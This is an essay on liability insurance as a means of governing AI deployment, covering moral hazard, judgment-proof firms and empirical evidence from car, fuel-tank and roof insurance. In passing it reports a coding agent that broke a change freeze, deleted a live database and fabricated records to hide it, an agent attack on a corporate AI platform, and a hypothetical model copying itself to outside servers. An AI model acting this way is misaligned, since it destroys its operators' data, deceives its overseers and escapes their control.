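# Using liability insurance to govern AI deployment, and the administrative law it requires

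## What liability insurance is and how it could change the way AI is deployed

Liability insurance is a contract under which an insurer pays what the policyholder legally owes to people it has harmed. Surgeons and trucking firms buy it, and most drivers have to. It does not cover the policyholder's own losses. If a truck hits a shop, the trucking firm's liability insurer pays for the damage to the shop, but the firm needs a separate policy to cover the truck.

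The developer that builds an artificial intelligence (AI) system or model, or the deployer that puts it to use with customers or the public, may face liability of this kind when the system harms someone. Much of the recent concern is about AI agents, which take a general instruction in ordinary language, make a plan and act on it (placing orders, moving funds, changing software) with little or no human supervision. An insurer that covers a firm using an agent loses money when the agent does damage, so it has a reason to care how the firm runs the agent. Some legal scholars and insurers therefore propose insurance as a way of governing AI. Others expect it to fail, largely because of how insurers fared with earlier technologies.

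### From a wrong answer to a higher premium

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on the airline's website had suggested that Moffatt could apply for a bereavement fare afterwards, but staff later explained that the airline did not allow this (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, ruling on the small claim, held that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, according to a law firm's summary, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024).

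An airline can bear a single $650 claim without insurance. But suppose its chatbot gives the same wrong answer to 2,000 people, who sue together for $1.3 million. (These figures, and the ones that follow, are invented.) The airline has a liability policy, bought through a broker, who found the cover and negotiated its terms. The premium, which is the price of the policy, buys one year of cover. The policy has a deductible of $100,000, which the airline must pay before the insurer pays anything, and above that a limit of $1 million, which is the most the insurer will pay. The insurer hires the lawyers and settles the case for $1.3 million. It pays $1 million, and the airline pays the $100,000 deductible and the $200,000 that exceeds the limit.

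The outcome depends on the policy's wording. An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from a policy. If this policy had excluded losses from AI, as many American insurers now propose to do, the airline would have paid the whole sum. If the insurer has bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, it will recover some of its $1 million from the reinsurer.

When the policy comes up for renewal, the insurer's underwriter asks what the airline has changed. The underwriter decides whether to cover an applicant, at what price and on what conditions. Here, the underwriter might raise the premium by 50% and renew only if the airline checks the chatbot against its actual fare rules before every update. The insurance contract would then give the people who run the chatbot an incentive to test it.

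In 2025 insurers in the Lloyd's of London market began selling a policy for this sort of loss. The policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, pays legal fees and compensation when a chatbot's errors lead to a lawsuit (The Decoder, *Lloyd’s insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*). Armilla assesses each model first and declines to cover error-prone ones (The Star, *Artificial intelligence insurance?*, 2025). Armilla says the policy would have covered Air Canada's loss if the chatbot had performed worse than expected (Armilla, *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*). This is the company's account of its own product, and under that condition the policy would not have covered a chatbot that was wrong only as often as expected.

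### Moral hazard and adverse selection

Insurance can also make people less careful. Suppose testing the chatbot costs the airline $20,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of the $1.3 million claim from 10 percent to 5 percent. Without insurance, testing saves the airline $65,000 a year on average, so it tests. With the policy above, and a premium that stays the same whatever the airline does, the airline would pay only $300,000 of the loss. Testing would then save it only $15,000 a year on average and still cost $20,000, so it stops testing. This is called moral hazard, when a policyholder has less reason to take care because someone else pays for the loss.

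The insurer can solve this by offering the airline a discount for testing, which would save the insurer $50,000 a year on average. Any discount between $5,000 and $50,000 leaves both of them better off. But the discount only gets the airline to do what it would have done without insurance. The insurer can reduce harm below that level only if the customer would have taken too little care without insurance, for instance because it did not know that the test worked or could not have paid the damages.

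A second problem is adverse selection. When an insurer charges everyone the same price, the riskiest customers tend to be the most eager to buy. Airlines with bad chatbots find the policy a bargain. As those with good ones stay away, the insurer's claims rise, it raises the price, and more of the careful airlines leave. To prevent this, the insurer must be able to tell the two groups apart. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says insurers often cannot do this for AI because they do not see which models their customers run, for what purpose, or whether the safeguards a customer describes exist.

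### How deployed agents fail

An insurer also has to know what can go wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the common failures of AI agents into four kinds. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that helps insurers price and cover AI risk and gains if this market grows. The co-authors include people from insurers, brokers, universities and AI developers.

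The most familiar risk is unreliable output, as with Air Canada's chatbot. An agent may also pursue the wrong goal. A coding agent made by the company Replit had instructions to freeze all changes, but it deleted a live database and then produced about 4,000 fake records that covered up the loss. Security holes are a third risk, since an agent with access to tools and data gives attackers new ways in. An autonomous agent exploited a flaw in Lilli, an internal AI platform at the consulting firm McKinsey with more than 40,000 users. Within two hours it could read and alter the platform's database, including the standing instructions that govern how the AI responds.

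Interactions among agents can go wrong even when each agent does well alone. In one experiment, two agents received the same scam, and each correctly judged it to be fake. They then confirmed each other's view without checking it independently, and became overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing. Nobody lost money, so an insurer learns little from the experiment about the size of a claim.

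Liability insurance covers only some of this damage, because it pays what the policyholder owes to others. A vendor may owe a customer if the vendor's agent wipes the customer's database, but a company whose own agent wipes its own database has no one to sue and needs a different policy.

### What an insurer can do about it

*Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff 2013) lists seven ways liability insurers influence the people they cover, most of which are ordinary parts of the insurance business.

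An insurer can refuse to sell a deployer a policy. That can shut the deployer out of a market because, as CSIS points out, business customers routinely turn away suppliers who cannot prove they have insurance. The insurer can also charge according to risk. In an article for the Cato Institute, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue give the example of car insurers, who often take 20 percent off the premium for owners who install Lojack, a transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. They compare such discounts to a tax on carelessness. An insurer only has to work out how far the device lowers the expected loss, and each customer can then decide whether it is worth the money, whereas a government agency has to decide whether everybody must install it.

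Insurers can reward safer companies with lower premiums if they can measure which companies are safer, but in insurance against hacking and data breaches they often could not. They relied on long questionnaires that missed how a company had set up its safeguards, and they priced mostly by revenue and industry, so companies that spent more on security seldom paid less for cover. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect the same with AI, because the systems are more varied and few insurers employ people who can audit them. They also expect brokers and customers to press for light checks. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, answers that even a crude premium rises with the scale of deployment and so discourages excessive activity. That is true, but a premium that doesn't depend on a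 company's safeguards gives an airline, for example, no reason to test its chatbot.

Where pricing is too coarse, the insurer can set conditions on coverage. *Insuring AI* (Lior, 2022) gives the example of an insurer that will cover a house only if it has locks on the doors and windows. Many cyber insurers likewise require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. Insurers can also use limits and deductibles, which leave part of every large loss with the policyholder.

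While a policy is in force, the insurer can inspect and advise the customer. Pollution insurers, for example, send engineers to look at how a landfill is built. According to Baker and Swedloff, an insurer's advice has one advantage over a consultant's, which is that the insurer pays if the loss happens anyway, whether or not the advice was negligent. Customers do not always want this advice. An insurance executive recalled preparing detailed recommendations for a company that had bought cover for its directors and officers, but the company sent them back because it did not want them in its files. Law firms seem more receptive. Swedloff's *How Law Firms Purchase Malpractice Insurance* found signs that firms ask insurers and brokers for help in avoiding claims, because no policy can cover all their losses from a malpractice claim.

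After a loss, the insurer can contest the claim. If the airline falsely stated on its application that it tested the chatbot every week, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy and pay nothing. Ben-Shahar and Logue defend this practice as a cheap way to keep applicants honest, since the insurer needs to investigate only those who make a claim. Handling claims should also teach an insurer what goes wrong. But Schwarcz and Wolff report that in cyber insurance, the lawyers insurers supplied sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because they feared the record would come out in court. Omitting this information lowers the bill for that incident, but it also makes future incidents harder to prevent.

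Insurers can also reduce risk beyond any single policy by paying for safety research and lobbying for rules. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to study and certify electrical equipment, which was then a new cause of fires. Car insurers later paid for crash tests and campaigned for compulsory airbags. They can have a financial reason to do so. An insurer that covers many of the houses in a street gains from every fire that does not spread, while each owner gains only from protecting one house. But insurers can also gain from higher risk, because demand for insurance rises when the world is more dangerous. *The Dark Side of Insurance* cites work by Avraham and Gilo (2022) on insurers' incentives to collaborate in keeping risk high.

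### The claim that insurers can regulate

All these levers exist, but it is disputed whether using them leaves the public safer than it would be without insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, offers a testable version of the claim that it does. In this version, buying insurance can reduce harm, despite moral hazard, compared with relying only on the threat of lawsuits, market pressure and self-interest. Trout uses the term "net regulatory effect" for the reduction in harm from insurers' preventive work minus the increase from moral hazard. AIUC did not fund this research.

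The idea developed in American law schools. Tom Baker and Thomas Farrish applied it to gun makers' liability in 2005. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Ben-Shahar and Logue generalised it, arguing that private insurers could in some areas replace government regulation of safety, because insurers have better information and competition pushes them to use it. Baker and Swedloff followed with their list of activities and concluded more cautiously that the extent of such regulation varies widely between fields. Lior applied the argument to AI, proposing that the existing insurance system could govern it without any special AI policy, but admitted that the evidence did not yet fully support the theory. One reason for that caution was the work of Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, the idea's most persistent critics, who coined the phrase "regulation thesis". In a passage from their 2022 article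 that Lior quotes, they conclude from recent studies that what most insurers do to reduce their customers' risks is "minimal, ineffective, or both". On this view, the discount for testing the chatbot is typical in that it corrects a problem insurance itself created.

Everyone in the debate accepts that insurers reduce harm in some cases but not all. Trout and the sceptics also agree that insurers will not reduce harm from AI without help from public policy.

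### Why administrative law matters

Administrative law governs where government agencies get their powers, how they must make rules and decide cases, and what a court can do when an agency makes a mistake. In the United States, a legislature usually starts by passing a statute that gives an agency a task and certain powers. The agency then writes detailed rules, normally after publishing a draft and inviting comments. A person or company harmed by the rules can ask a court to strike them down, for example because the statute didn't give the agency the power to make them or because the agency didn't explain its choice.

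If a legislature required any company whose AI agent sells tickets to carry liability insurance, the statute would probably not set the minimum coverage for every kind of agent or specify which tests an insurer should accept. A government agency would have to decide both, and a ticket seller that thought the minimum was unreasonable could sue the agency.

Insurers are themselves regulated, in the United States mainly by state officials, because a 1945 federal law, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, leaves most insurance regulation to the states. Mocsary (2022) describes the states' control as close to complete. Many states regulate what insurers may charge, or how much more they may charge one group of customers than another, though Tennyson (2007) found that the extent varied by state and by type of insurance. An insurer may therefore need an official's approval to offer a discount for well-tested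 chatbots. It may also need approval to exclude AI-related damage from a policy. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude such damage from corporate policies, according to press reports that CSIS cites.

Insurance regulators oversee insurers' solvency and treatment of consumers. They do not generally tell insurers which risks to take on, and insurers have no duty to weigh any public interest beyond their own losses. CSIS is uncomfortable leaving safety standards to such companies, but argues that federal statutes on new technology have often failed to pass or come too late. If a legislature wanted insurers to set standards for AI agents and wanted those standards checked on the public's behalf, it would have to assign an agency to check them.

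## Deciding whether insurance would reduce harm

As the airline chatbot example showed, insurance can reduce harm only if the company buying it would otherwise take too little care. A company that knew its AI system's risks exactly and was certain to pay for any harm would already take every precaution worth its cost.

Trout turned this idea into a two-step test in December 2025. An analyst first looks for anything that distorts how much care a firm takes before it buys insurance. For example, the firm may have too few assets to pay for an accident, be racing rivals for customers, or expect a government bailout. The larger these distortions, the more insurance could achieve. The analyst then considers whether insurers would correct them, which depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market. Insurance can also make a firm less careful, and this moral hazard grows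 as the policy's limit rises. The test relies on judgment and doesn't quantify these effects, so it can show where insurance is more promising but not how many accidents it would prevent.

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A firm is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. In Shavell's model (*The Judgment Proof Problem*, 1986), such a firm has too little reason to prevent an accident that would cost others far more than the firm owns, because it can lose only its own assets.

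A firm with $100 million in assets might have an AI system with a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. A precaution costing $2 million a year would halve that chance. (The figures are invented, but the proportions match an example in Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005).) Without insurance, the firm can lose only its $100 million, so its expected loss is $1 million a year. The precaution would save it $0.5 million a year, which is less than the $2 million cost, so the firm skips it. But the precaution would have reduced the average harm to society from $10 million a year to $5 million.

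Now suppose the firm has a policy covering the whole $1 billion, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims. The premium is $10 million without the precaution and $5 million with it, so the firm spends the $2 million on the precaution. If the insurer charges $10 million either way, the firm has no reason to spend it. The table gives the average yearly cost in each case, in millions of dollars, including the cost of the precaution.

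| Who bears the cost | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Is it worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 10 | 7 | Yes |
| Firm, uninsured | 1 | 2.5 | No |
| Firm, full cover priced by risk | 10 | 7 | Yes |
| Firm, full cover at a flat premium | 10 | 12 | No |
| Firm, $300 million limit priced by risk | 4 | 4 | Breaks even |

A flat premium can be worse than no insurance. If the same precaution cost only $300,000, an uninsured firm would buy it to save $500,000, but a fully insured firm paying a flat premium would not. Shavell's model gives the same result. When the law requires full cover, firms take the right amount of care if insurers can observe it, and none if they can't.

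The firm does not need full cover to have a reason to act. The precaution lowers the chance of an accident by half a percentage point, so it pays for itself once $400 million is at stake. The firm's own assets supply $100 million, and a policy with a limit of at least $300 million supplies the rest. (The true figure is slightly higher, because paying the premium leaves the firm with a little less to lose.)

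That limit would still be too low to encourage some other precautions. Suppose a precaution would reduce the harm from $1 billion to $500 million without changing the chance of an accident. The insurer would pay its $300 million and the firm would lose its $100 million in both cases, so neither would gain from the precaution. More generally, an essay in Noema argues that a company has no financial reason to care about harm beyond what its assets and insurance can cover.

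Insurance also affects whether the firm runs the system at all. Suppose the system earns $6 million a year and benefits nobody else. The uninsured firm expects to pay $1 million in damages, so it keeps the system running. But even with the precaution, the system costs society $7 million a year. With full cover priced by risk, the firm would pay that $7 million itself, so it would shut the system down.

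This firm would not choose to buy the policy, because it would be paying $7 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $1 million. In Shavell's model, a firm in this position buys no cover if it is indifferent to risk, and a cautious firm buys it only if its assets are above a certain level. This is the standard economic argument for an insurance requirement, a legal rule that a firm may carry on an activity only with proof of insurance or another accepted means of paying for harm. A government could instead require the firm to hold $400 million in assets, but that would exclude the $100 million firm even if it could easily afford the premium. Shavell finds that an asset requirement may still be the better rule where insurers can't observe how much care a firm takes, because it doesn't weaken the incentive to take care for firms that meet it.

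The example depends mainly on the insurer being able to see whether the firm takes the precaution and knowing how much the precaution helps. Shavell points out that insurers can check for a safety device more easily than they can check how people behave. An insurer can confirm that a firm has safety tests for its AI system, but would struggle to know whether staff take the results seriously.

The example also assumes that the firm always has to pay for the harm it causes, up to the value of its assets. The Institute for Law & AI (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* on frontier AI, warned that insurance probably will not work without liability. The kind of liability matters too. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so taking the precaution could free it from liability altogether. An uninsured firm would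 then find the precaution worthwhile with $200 million in assets instead of $400 million, though the firm in the example would still skip it.

Finally, real insurers charge more than their expected claims. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for a leading AI developer, compared with the fair price of 1 percent in the example. A firm paying several times its expected losses might abandon a system that was worth running.

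### Races, bailouts and overconfidence

Even an AI developer with plenty of money can take too little care, because delaying a launch for more safety testing may lose it customers to a rival. Competition encourages safety improvements that customers notice, such as a chatbot that stops inventing facts. But customers can't easily tell whether a developer has made a rare disaster less likely, so it has less commercial reason to spend money on that. As evidence that developers neglect such risks, Trout cites press reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and a survey in which about 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey doesn't show how much safety research would be enough.

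An insurer has no stake in which developer wins the race, so it could hold all of them to the same minimum standard. Premiums alone would not achieve this because, as Trout concedes, a fair premium leaves a racing firm facing the same trade-off as before. Suppose the $2 million precaution also delayed a product, and the firm lost $20 million in profits to its rivals. A $5 million discount would not persuade the firm to take the precaution, even though society loses little when profits move from one firm to another. The insurer would have to refuse to cover the firm unless it took the precaution, and the firm would have to need the cover.

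Financial distress can make the problem worse. A start-up running out of money may worry more about its next funding round than about an unlikely accident. In a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, a firm mainly in danger of failing through low profits takes even less care than its limited assets alone would lead one to expect, while a firm mainly in danger from lawsuits may take too much. Evans and Gilpatric doubt that insurance would do much to correct these effects. Trout disagrees, partly because insurers in their model can change only the premium, whereas real insurers can also impose safety rules or refuse to cover a firm.

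A firm may also expect the government to rescue it, or to pay for the emergency response and help the victims. Governments can't easily convince a firm that they won't, especially if it matters to the economy. Insurance premiums make the firm pay in advance for some of the harm it might cause, but only up to the policy's limit.

Overconfidence is a different distortion, because the firm misjudges its own interests. People often treat very small probabilities as zero, and research finds that managers do too. In a race, the fastest developer may also be the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurers have more reason to consider rare losses, partly because their regulators require it. European insurers must hold enough capital to have a 99.5 percent chance of surviving a year of foreseeable risks. This helps only with dangers someone has thought of. After reviewing how insurers priced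 several kinds of catastrophe, Trout concluded that they handle recognised risks fairly well, but that risks they had never considered have caused them ruinous losses.

Developers underfund safety research because each pays for its own while rivals can copy the results. According to a post published by the Institute for Law & AI, liability alone is poorly suited to solving this problem because such research is a public good. An insurer covering every leading developer could fund such research and recover the cost through fewer claims. Competing insurers would face the same problem as developers, because after one paid to make a customer safer, another could offer that customer a lower premium.

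### Why harm to strangers matters more

The case for insurance is weaker when accidents are small and the victims are customers. If an AI travel assistant keeps booking the wrong hotels, people stop using it, so its developer loses sales even if nobody sues. The developer also learns quickly because the mistakes are frequent. Insurance weakens the threat of lawsuits, but this does less harm when the market already gives the developer a reason to be careful. For the same reason, insurers have less room to improve the developer's precautions.

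People who are not a developer's customers cannot protect themselves by taking their business elsewhere. The Institute for Law & AI post notes that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable AI, while third parties who had no say bear most of the risk. Trout gives the example of a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes. Few customers would have paid extra beforehand to make that less likely. When the harm is also rare and severe, it may exceed the firm's assets, and managers who expect to leave within a few years have little reason to spend money preventing it.

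The distinction between customers and strangers is less clear than this suggests. Customers can punish only the defects they notice, and a business may find it very hard to judge a complicated AI system before buying it. An insurer's willingness to cover the system could be a useful sign of quality, because the insurer loses money if it misjudges the system. But since companies have already begun selling such cover, Trout sees less reason for the government to require it. A product may also harm someone other than its buyer. If an employer's AI tool wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant cannot switch to a different tool.

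### Which insurers would make the effort

Insurers do the most to prevent losses when a single policy could cost them a great deal. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Small customers tend to get a standard policy and little advice. When a risk is new but modest, insurers often sell limited cover and learn from claims what it costs them. They can't afford to learn about a new catastrophic risk that way, so they usually refuse to cover it. If governments push them into the market, they have to study the risk beforehand.

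An insurer's ownership and specialisation also affect how well it prevents losses. A mutual is owned by its policyholders, so each member helps pay for the others' accidents and has a reason to monitor the other members. Specialist insurers can afford to employ experts in one industry. Even sceptics of regulation by insurance accept that both kinds can be good at preventing losses.

The test gives quite different results for different firms. A small travel agency with $2 million in assets and a chatbot that takes bookings could not pay for a large accident, so in principle insurance could strengthen its weak incentive to prevent one. But most of its errors will be small ones that annoy its own customers. If its premium is $5,000 a year, the insurer will not spend $20,000 on an audit, and without one it can't reward careful testing. Cover might even encourage the agency to take more risk,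 for instance by letting its chatbot issue refunds. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, warns that insured users may use agents in higher-stakes settings, and proposes that policyholders bear part of each loss. A condition that the insurer could easily check, such as a cap on the size of a refund, would probably do more good than a discount.

A large bank with $50 billion in capital is in nearly the opposite position. If it faced the same 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, the $2 million precaution would save it $5 million a year, so it has reason to take the precaution even without insurance. The insurer would watch such a valuable customer closely but find less to fix. Having to pay a yearly premium might still make managers notice a risk that they would otherwise leave to their successors. The bank might also be counting on a government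 rescue, but a loss that led to one would probably be far larger than its policy. Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover.

The frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models, are the hardest case. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), argued for compulsory insurance partly because these companies were to some extent judgment-proof. The 2025 article finds that this is not the main problem. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a $20 billion judgment would not have bankrupted them. It might have bankrupted some start-ups, and OpenAI had reportedly lost $5 billion in 2024. By July 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic had grown to a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone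 underestimated it* (October 2026). This growth makes lack of assets a weaker argument for insuring the leaders, although revenue is not money set aside for victims.

Trout thinks that the race for market share, overconfidence and the undersupply of safety research matter more, partly because of a gut feeling that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. If that is right, premiums may not change their behavior much either. At 10 percent of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which is little to a company with tens of billions in revenue. Insurers would have to influence such a company mainly through research and the conditions of its cover, and to choose good conditions they would need to know which safeguards work.

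Most of the people who might know how to make frontier AI safer work for its developers. A mutual insurer, owned by the developers it covers, could borrow their engineers, but the developers would have to form it first. Unless the law required otherwise, insurers would mostly exclude catastrophic losses. Insurance could reduce harm the most at the frontier, but for these reasons it is also least likely to do so there without legislation.

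### Objections

A liability insurer loses money when its customer has to pay for a harm, so it can save money without making harm less likely. It can help keep damaging evidence out of court, as happens in cyber insurance, or recommend safeguards that would impress a judge but do little to prevent accidents. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do this because it is often easier than finding out which safeguards work. Trout considers this the worst way regulation by insurance can fail, and proposes clearer and stricter liability as the remedy. If a developer must pay for certain accidents however careful it was, evidence about its care matters less, and preventing the accidents becomes the better investment.

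Stricter liability would also remove a problem with one dominant insurer. Under a negligence rule, courts often compare a firm's conduct with the usual practice in its industry. An insurer covering the whole industry might not want to pay for research that raised the usual standard, because its other customers could then lose cases they would have won. This answer to the objection is sound in theory, but it requires a change in the law that insurers cannot make.

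Insurers may also compete by charging too little. In a new market, a low price brings in customers and claims data, and the underwriter who sets it may have left the job before the losses arrive. In the earlier example, if competition pushed premiums more than 60 percent below expected claims, the discount for the precaution would fall below $2 million and the firm would stop taking the precaution. Trout suggests accepting only insurers with strong financial ratings, and expects a specialist with little competition to price more carefully. But an insurer with a strong rating, which reflects its ability to pay claims, could still charge careless developers too little, because a big company can lose money on one small line of business for years without endangering itself.

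Some critics worry that if insurers appear to be handling safety, governments will not regulate it or develop the expertise to do so. Schwarcz and Wolff think this happened in cybersecurity. In their view, mandatory incident reporting could have begun twenty years earlier if officials had not assumed that the private sector, led by insurers, would collect the data. For AI, they prefer laws such as California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, which requires large AI companies to report risks and safeguards.

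Trout accepts the danger but replies that private and public regulation can support each other. The threat of government action can keep an industry's own rules strict, and insurers sometimes try out a safety measure before lobbying to make it compulsory, as they did with airbags. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue in their Cato Institute article that insurers are better informed than regulators, but this does not apply where insurers have no data either. Compulsory reporting would give both insurers and regulators data, so a government need not choose between them.

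Regulation and insurance also correct different mistakes. A regulator could order the firm in the example to take the $2 million precaution, which would correct its lack of care even if no insurer could observe the precaution. But Shavell notes that safety rules do not make a firm pay for the harm that remains. The uninsured firm would take the precaution, expect to pay $0.5 million a year in damages, and keep running a system that earns it $6 million and costs society $7 million. A premium that reflected the remaining risk would make the system unprofitable, so the firm would stop running it.

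Insurers have no financial reason to prevent harm that never leads to a successful claim, because they have no payouts to avoid. Victims may not know that an AI system harmed them, or may be unable to prove which company was responsible. Sometimes the harm is spread across so many people that nobody loses enough to sue. Preventing these kinds of harm is therefore a job for direct regulation.

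## Checking statistical evidence from other fields

The best evidence on how many accidents insurance prevents comes from older risks such as car crashes, leaking fuel tanks and abandoned oil wells, where researchers could count the damage before and after a change in insurance. Their results differ partly because they studied different changes, such as getting insurance for the first time, paying a premium that depends on risk, or being required by law to buy cover. Each of these may affect how careful people are.

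### Drivers who had no insurance before

Most American states made car insurance compulsory after 1970. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) used these laws to look for moral hazard among drivers. It compared traffic deaths across all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, controlling for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes.

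In the working-paper version, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) estimate that compulsory insurance cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13 percent. The laws had no clear effect on traffic deaths. But when they estimated the effect on drivers who bought insurance only because of the law, they found that each one-percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised deaths by about 2 percent. They explain the difference by suggesting that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully because they were now breaking the law, which offset some of the harm.

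That explanation is plausible, but the study has no data on how anyone drove. The economists inferred a large effect of insurance from laws that had no clear effect on deaths overall, and their estimate was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at the four years around each law. Still, the study is some evidence of moral hazard where one might expect little, since careless drivers risk their own lives as well as lawsuits. A company running a chatbot doesn't have that physical danger as a reason to be careful.

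The amount of cover may matter too. *On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, found higher traffic death rates where states raised the minimum cover drivers had to buy. This fits the theory that moral hazard grows with a policy's limit, although states that raise their minimum may differ from other states in ways the study did not control for.

Cohen and Dehejia also studied no-fault laws, under which a driver's own insurer pays for injuries whoever caused the crash, and victims lose some of their right to sue. Comparing states that had these laws with states that had only compulsory insurance, they found about 6 percent more deaths under no-fault. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether no-fault laws increased deaths, reduced them or made no difference, but had not separated the limits on lawsuits from the insurance requirements that came with them. The 6 percent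 is therefore an estimate of the effect of weaker liability, not evidence against insurance.

### Fuel tanks with flat fees and with risk-based premiums

Gas stations keep fuel in underground tanks, which can rust and leak into drinking water. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency issued rules requiring tank owners to show that they could pay to clean up a leak and compensate the people it harmed. The EPA (2014) accepts several kinds of proof, including insurance, a guarantee, a letter of credit, a trust fund and coverage from a state fund. An owner who chose insurance needed at least $1 million of coverage per leak.

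Many tank owners complained that they couldn't find or afford insurance, so Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds. Such funds typically charged about $100 a year for each tank, whatever its condition, and drew most of their money from a fuel tax. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

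Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. In 2004, one large insurer's basic premium ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost about $3,000 more than a basic one, but it saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value at the time of purchase. Some insurers refused to cover the worst tanks.

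*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states, using records of about 236,000 tanks. The table shows the average number of leaks a year per 100 facilities, including facilities that had closed.

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
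| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's did, or about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years. An average clean-up cost $125,000, so the saving was about $400 million.

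About half of the extra improvement came from stations that stayed open throughout, and the rest came from stations that closed. Michigan did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois, but the ones it lost had been leakier. This is consistent with premiums making the worst tanks too expensive to keep.

The main weakness is that only one state switched. Michigan also began with more old tanks than its neighbours, so it had more to gain from the federal deadline regardless of any change in insurance. If Michigan's leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, rather than by the same number of leaks, it would have ended at about 3.5 per 100 facilities. Private insurance would then account for roughly 2,000 avoided leaks, not 3,200. The study's margins of error cover mistakes in recording leaks, but not the chance that something else changed in Michigan around 1995. Yin,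 Kunreuther and White call for similar studies in the nine other states that later closed their funds.

The study also finds it unlikely that owners with private insurance hid leaks to keep their premiums down, since failing to report a leak could cost $11,000 a day, and an inspection would probably find it when the owner replaced the tank or sold the site.

This is the strongest evidence that risk-based pricing can reduce accidents, but the study compares risk-priced insurance with flat-fee insurance. Tank owners in all three states had cover, and the flat-fee funds may have made owners more careless than they would have been without it. The study therefore does not measure the net regulatory effect of insurance, and some of Michigan's gain may have come from undoing harm that the state fund had caused.

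The state funds were supposed to cover only owners who met federal technical standards, but an EPA official told the researchers that administrators were reluctant to withhold payment because that could leave a polluted site without money to clean it up. A government fund for victims of AI accidents would face the same difficulty if it tried to punish a careless deployer by refusing to pay.

### Storm-resistant roofs in Alabama

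Alabama requires state-licensed insurers to give discounts to owners of houses built to the Fortified standard, which calls for stronger roof fastenings and a sealed roof deck. The highest level, Gold, adds protection for doors, windows and walls. The discounts are 20 to 50 percent of the wind portion of the premium.

After Hurricane Sally hit the coast in September 2020, the state collected data from 86 insurers. The Alabama Department of Insurance and Center for Risk and Insurance Research's *Performance of IBHS FORTIFIED Home Construction in Hurricane Sally* (2025) compared 7,417 Fortified houses with 25,093 conventional ones. About 26 percent of the conventional houses had a claim, compared with 12 percent of those with a Fortified roof and 8 percent of those at the Gold level. Fortified houses still did better when the researchers compared each one with the nearest conventional house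 within a quarter of a mile.

Insurers paid $2.59 in claims for every dollar of premium on conventional houses and $0.98 on Gold houses, even after the discounts. The discounts were therefore smaller than the savings in this storm, though an insurer would need data from more than one storm to set a fair price.

The study has not yet adjusted for the age of the roofs, so some of the benefit may come from Fortified roofs being newer. The department that co-wrote it also runs the discounts and a grant programme for the same roofs, so it has an interest in their success. A larger problem with using the study as evidence about insurance is that it tests only the roofs, and not whether the discounts persuaded people to fit them.

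The timing suggests that discounts alone did little. They began in 2009, but a chart in *Resilience in Alabama* (Powell 2025) shows only 333 Fortified designations by 2014. Alabama issued its first grants in 2016, paying up to $10,000 towards a job that cost about $13,000 on average. By 2025 the state had more than 53,000 Fortified houses, but the grants had paid directly for only about 8,700 of them. The grants also gave local builders a reason to learn the method, and several coastal towns had meanwhile added similar requirements to their building codes. These figures don't show how many owners would have done the work for the discount alone.

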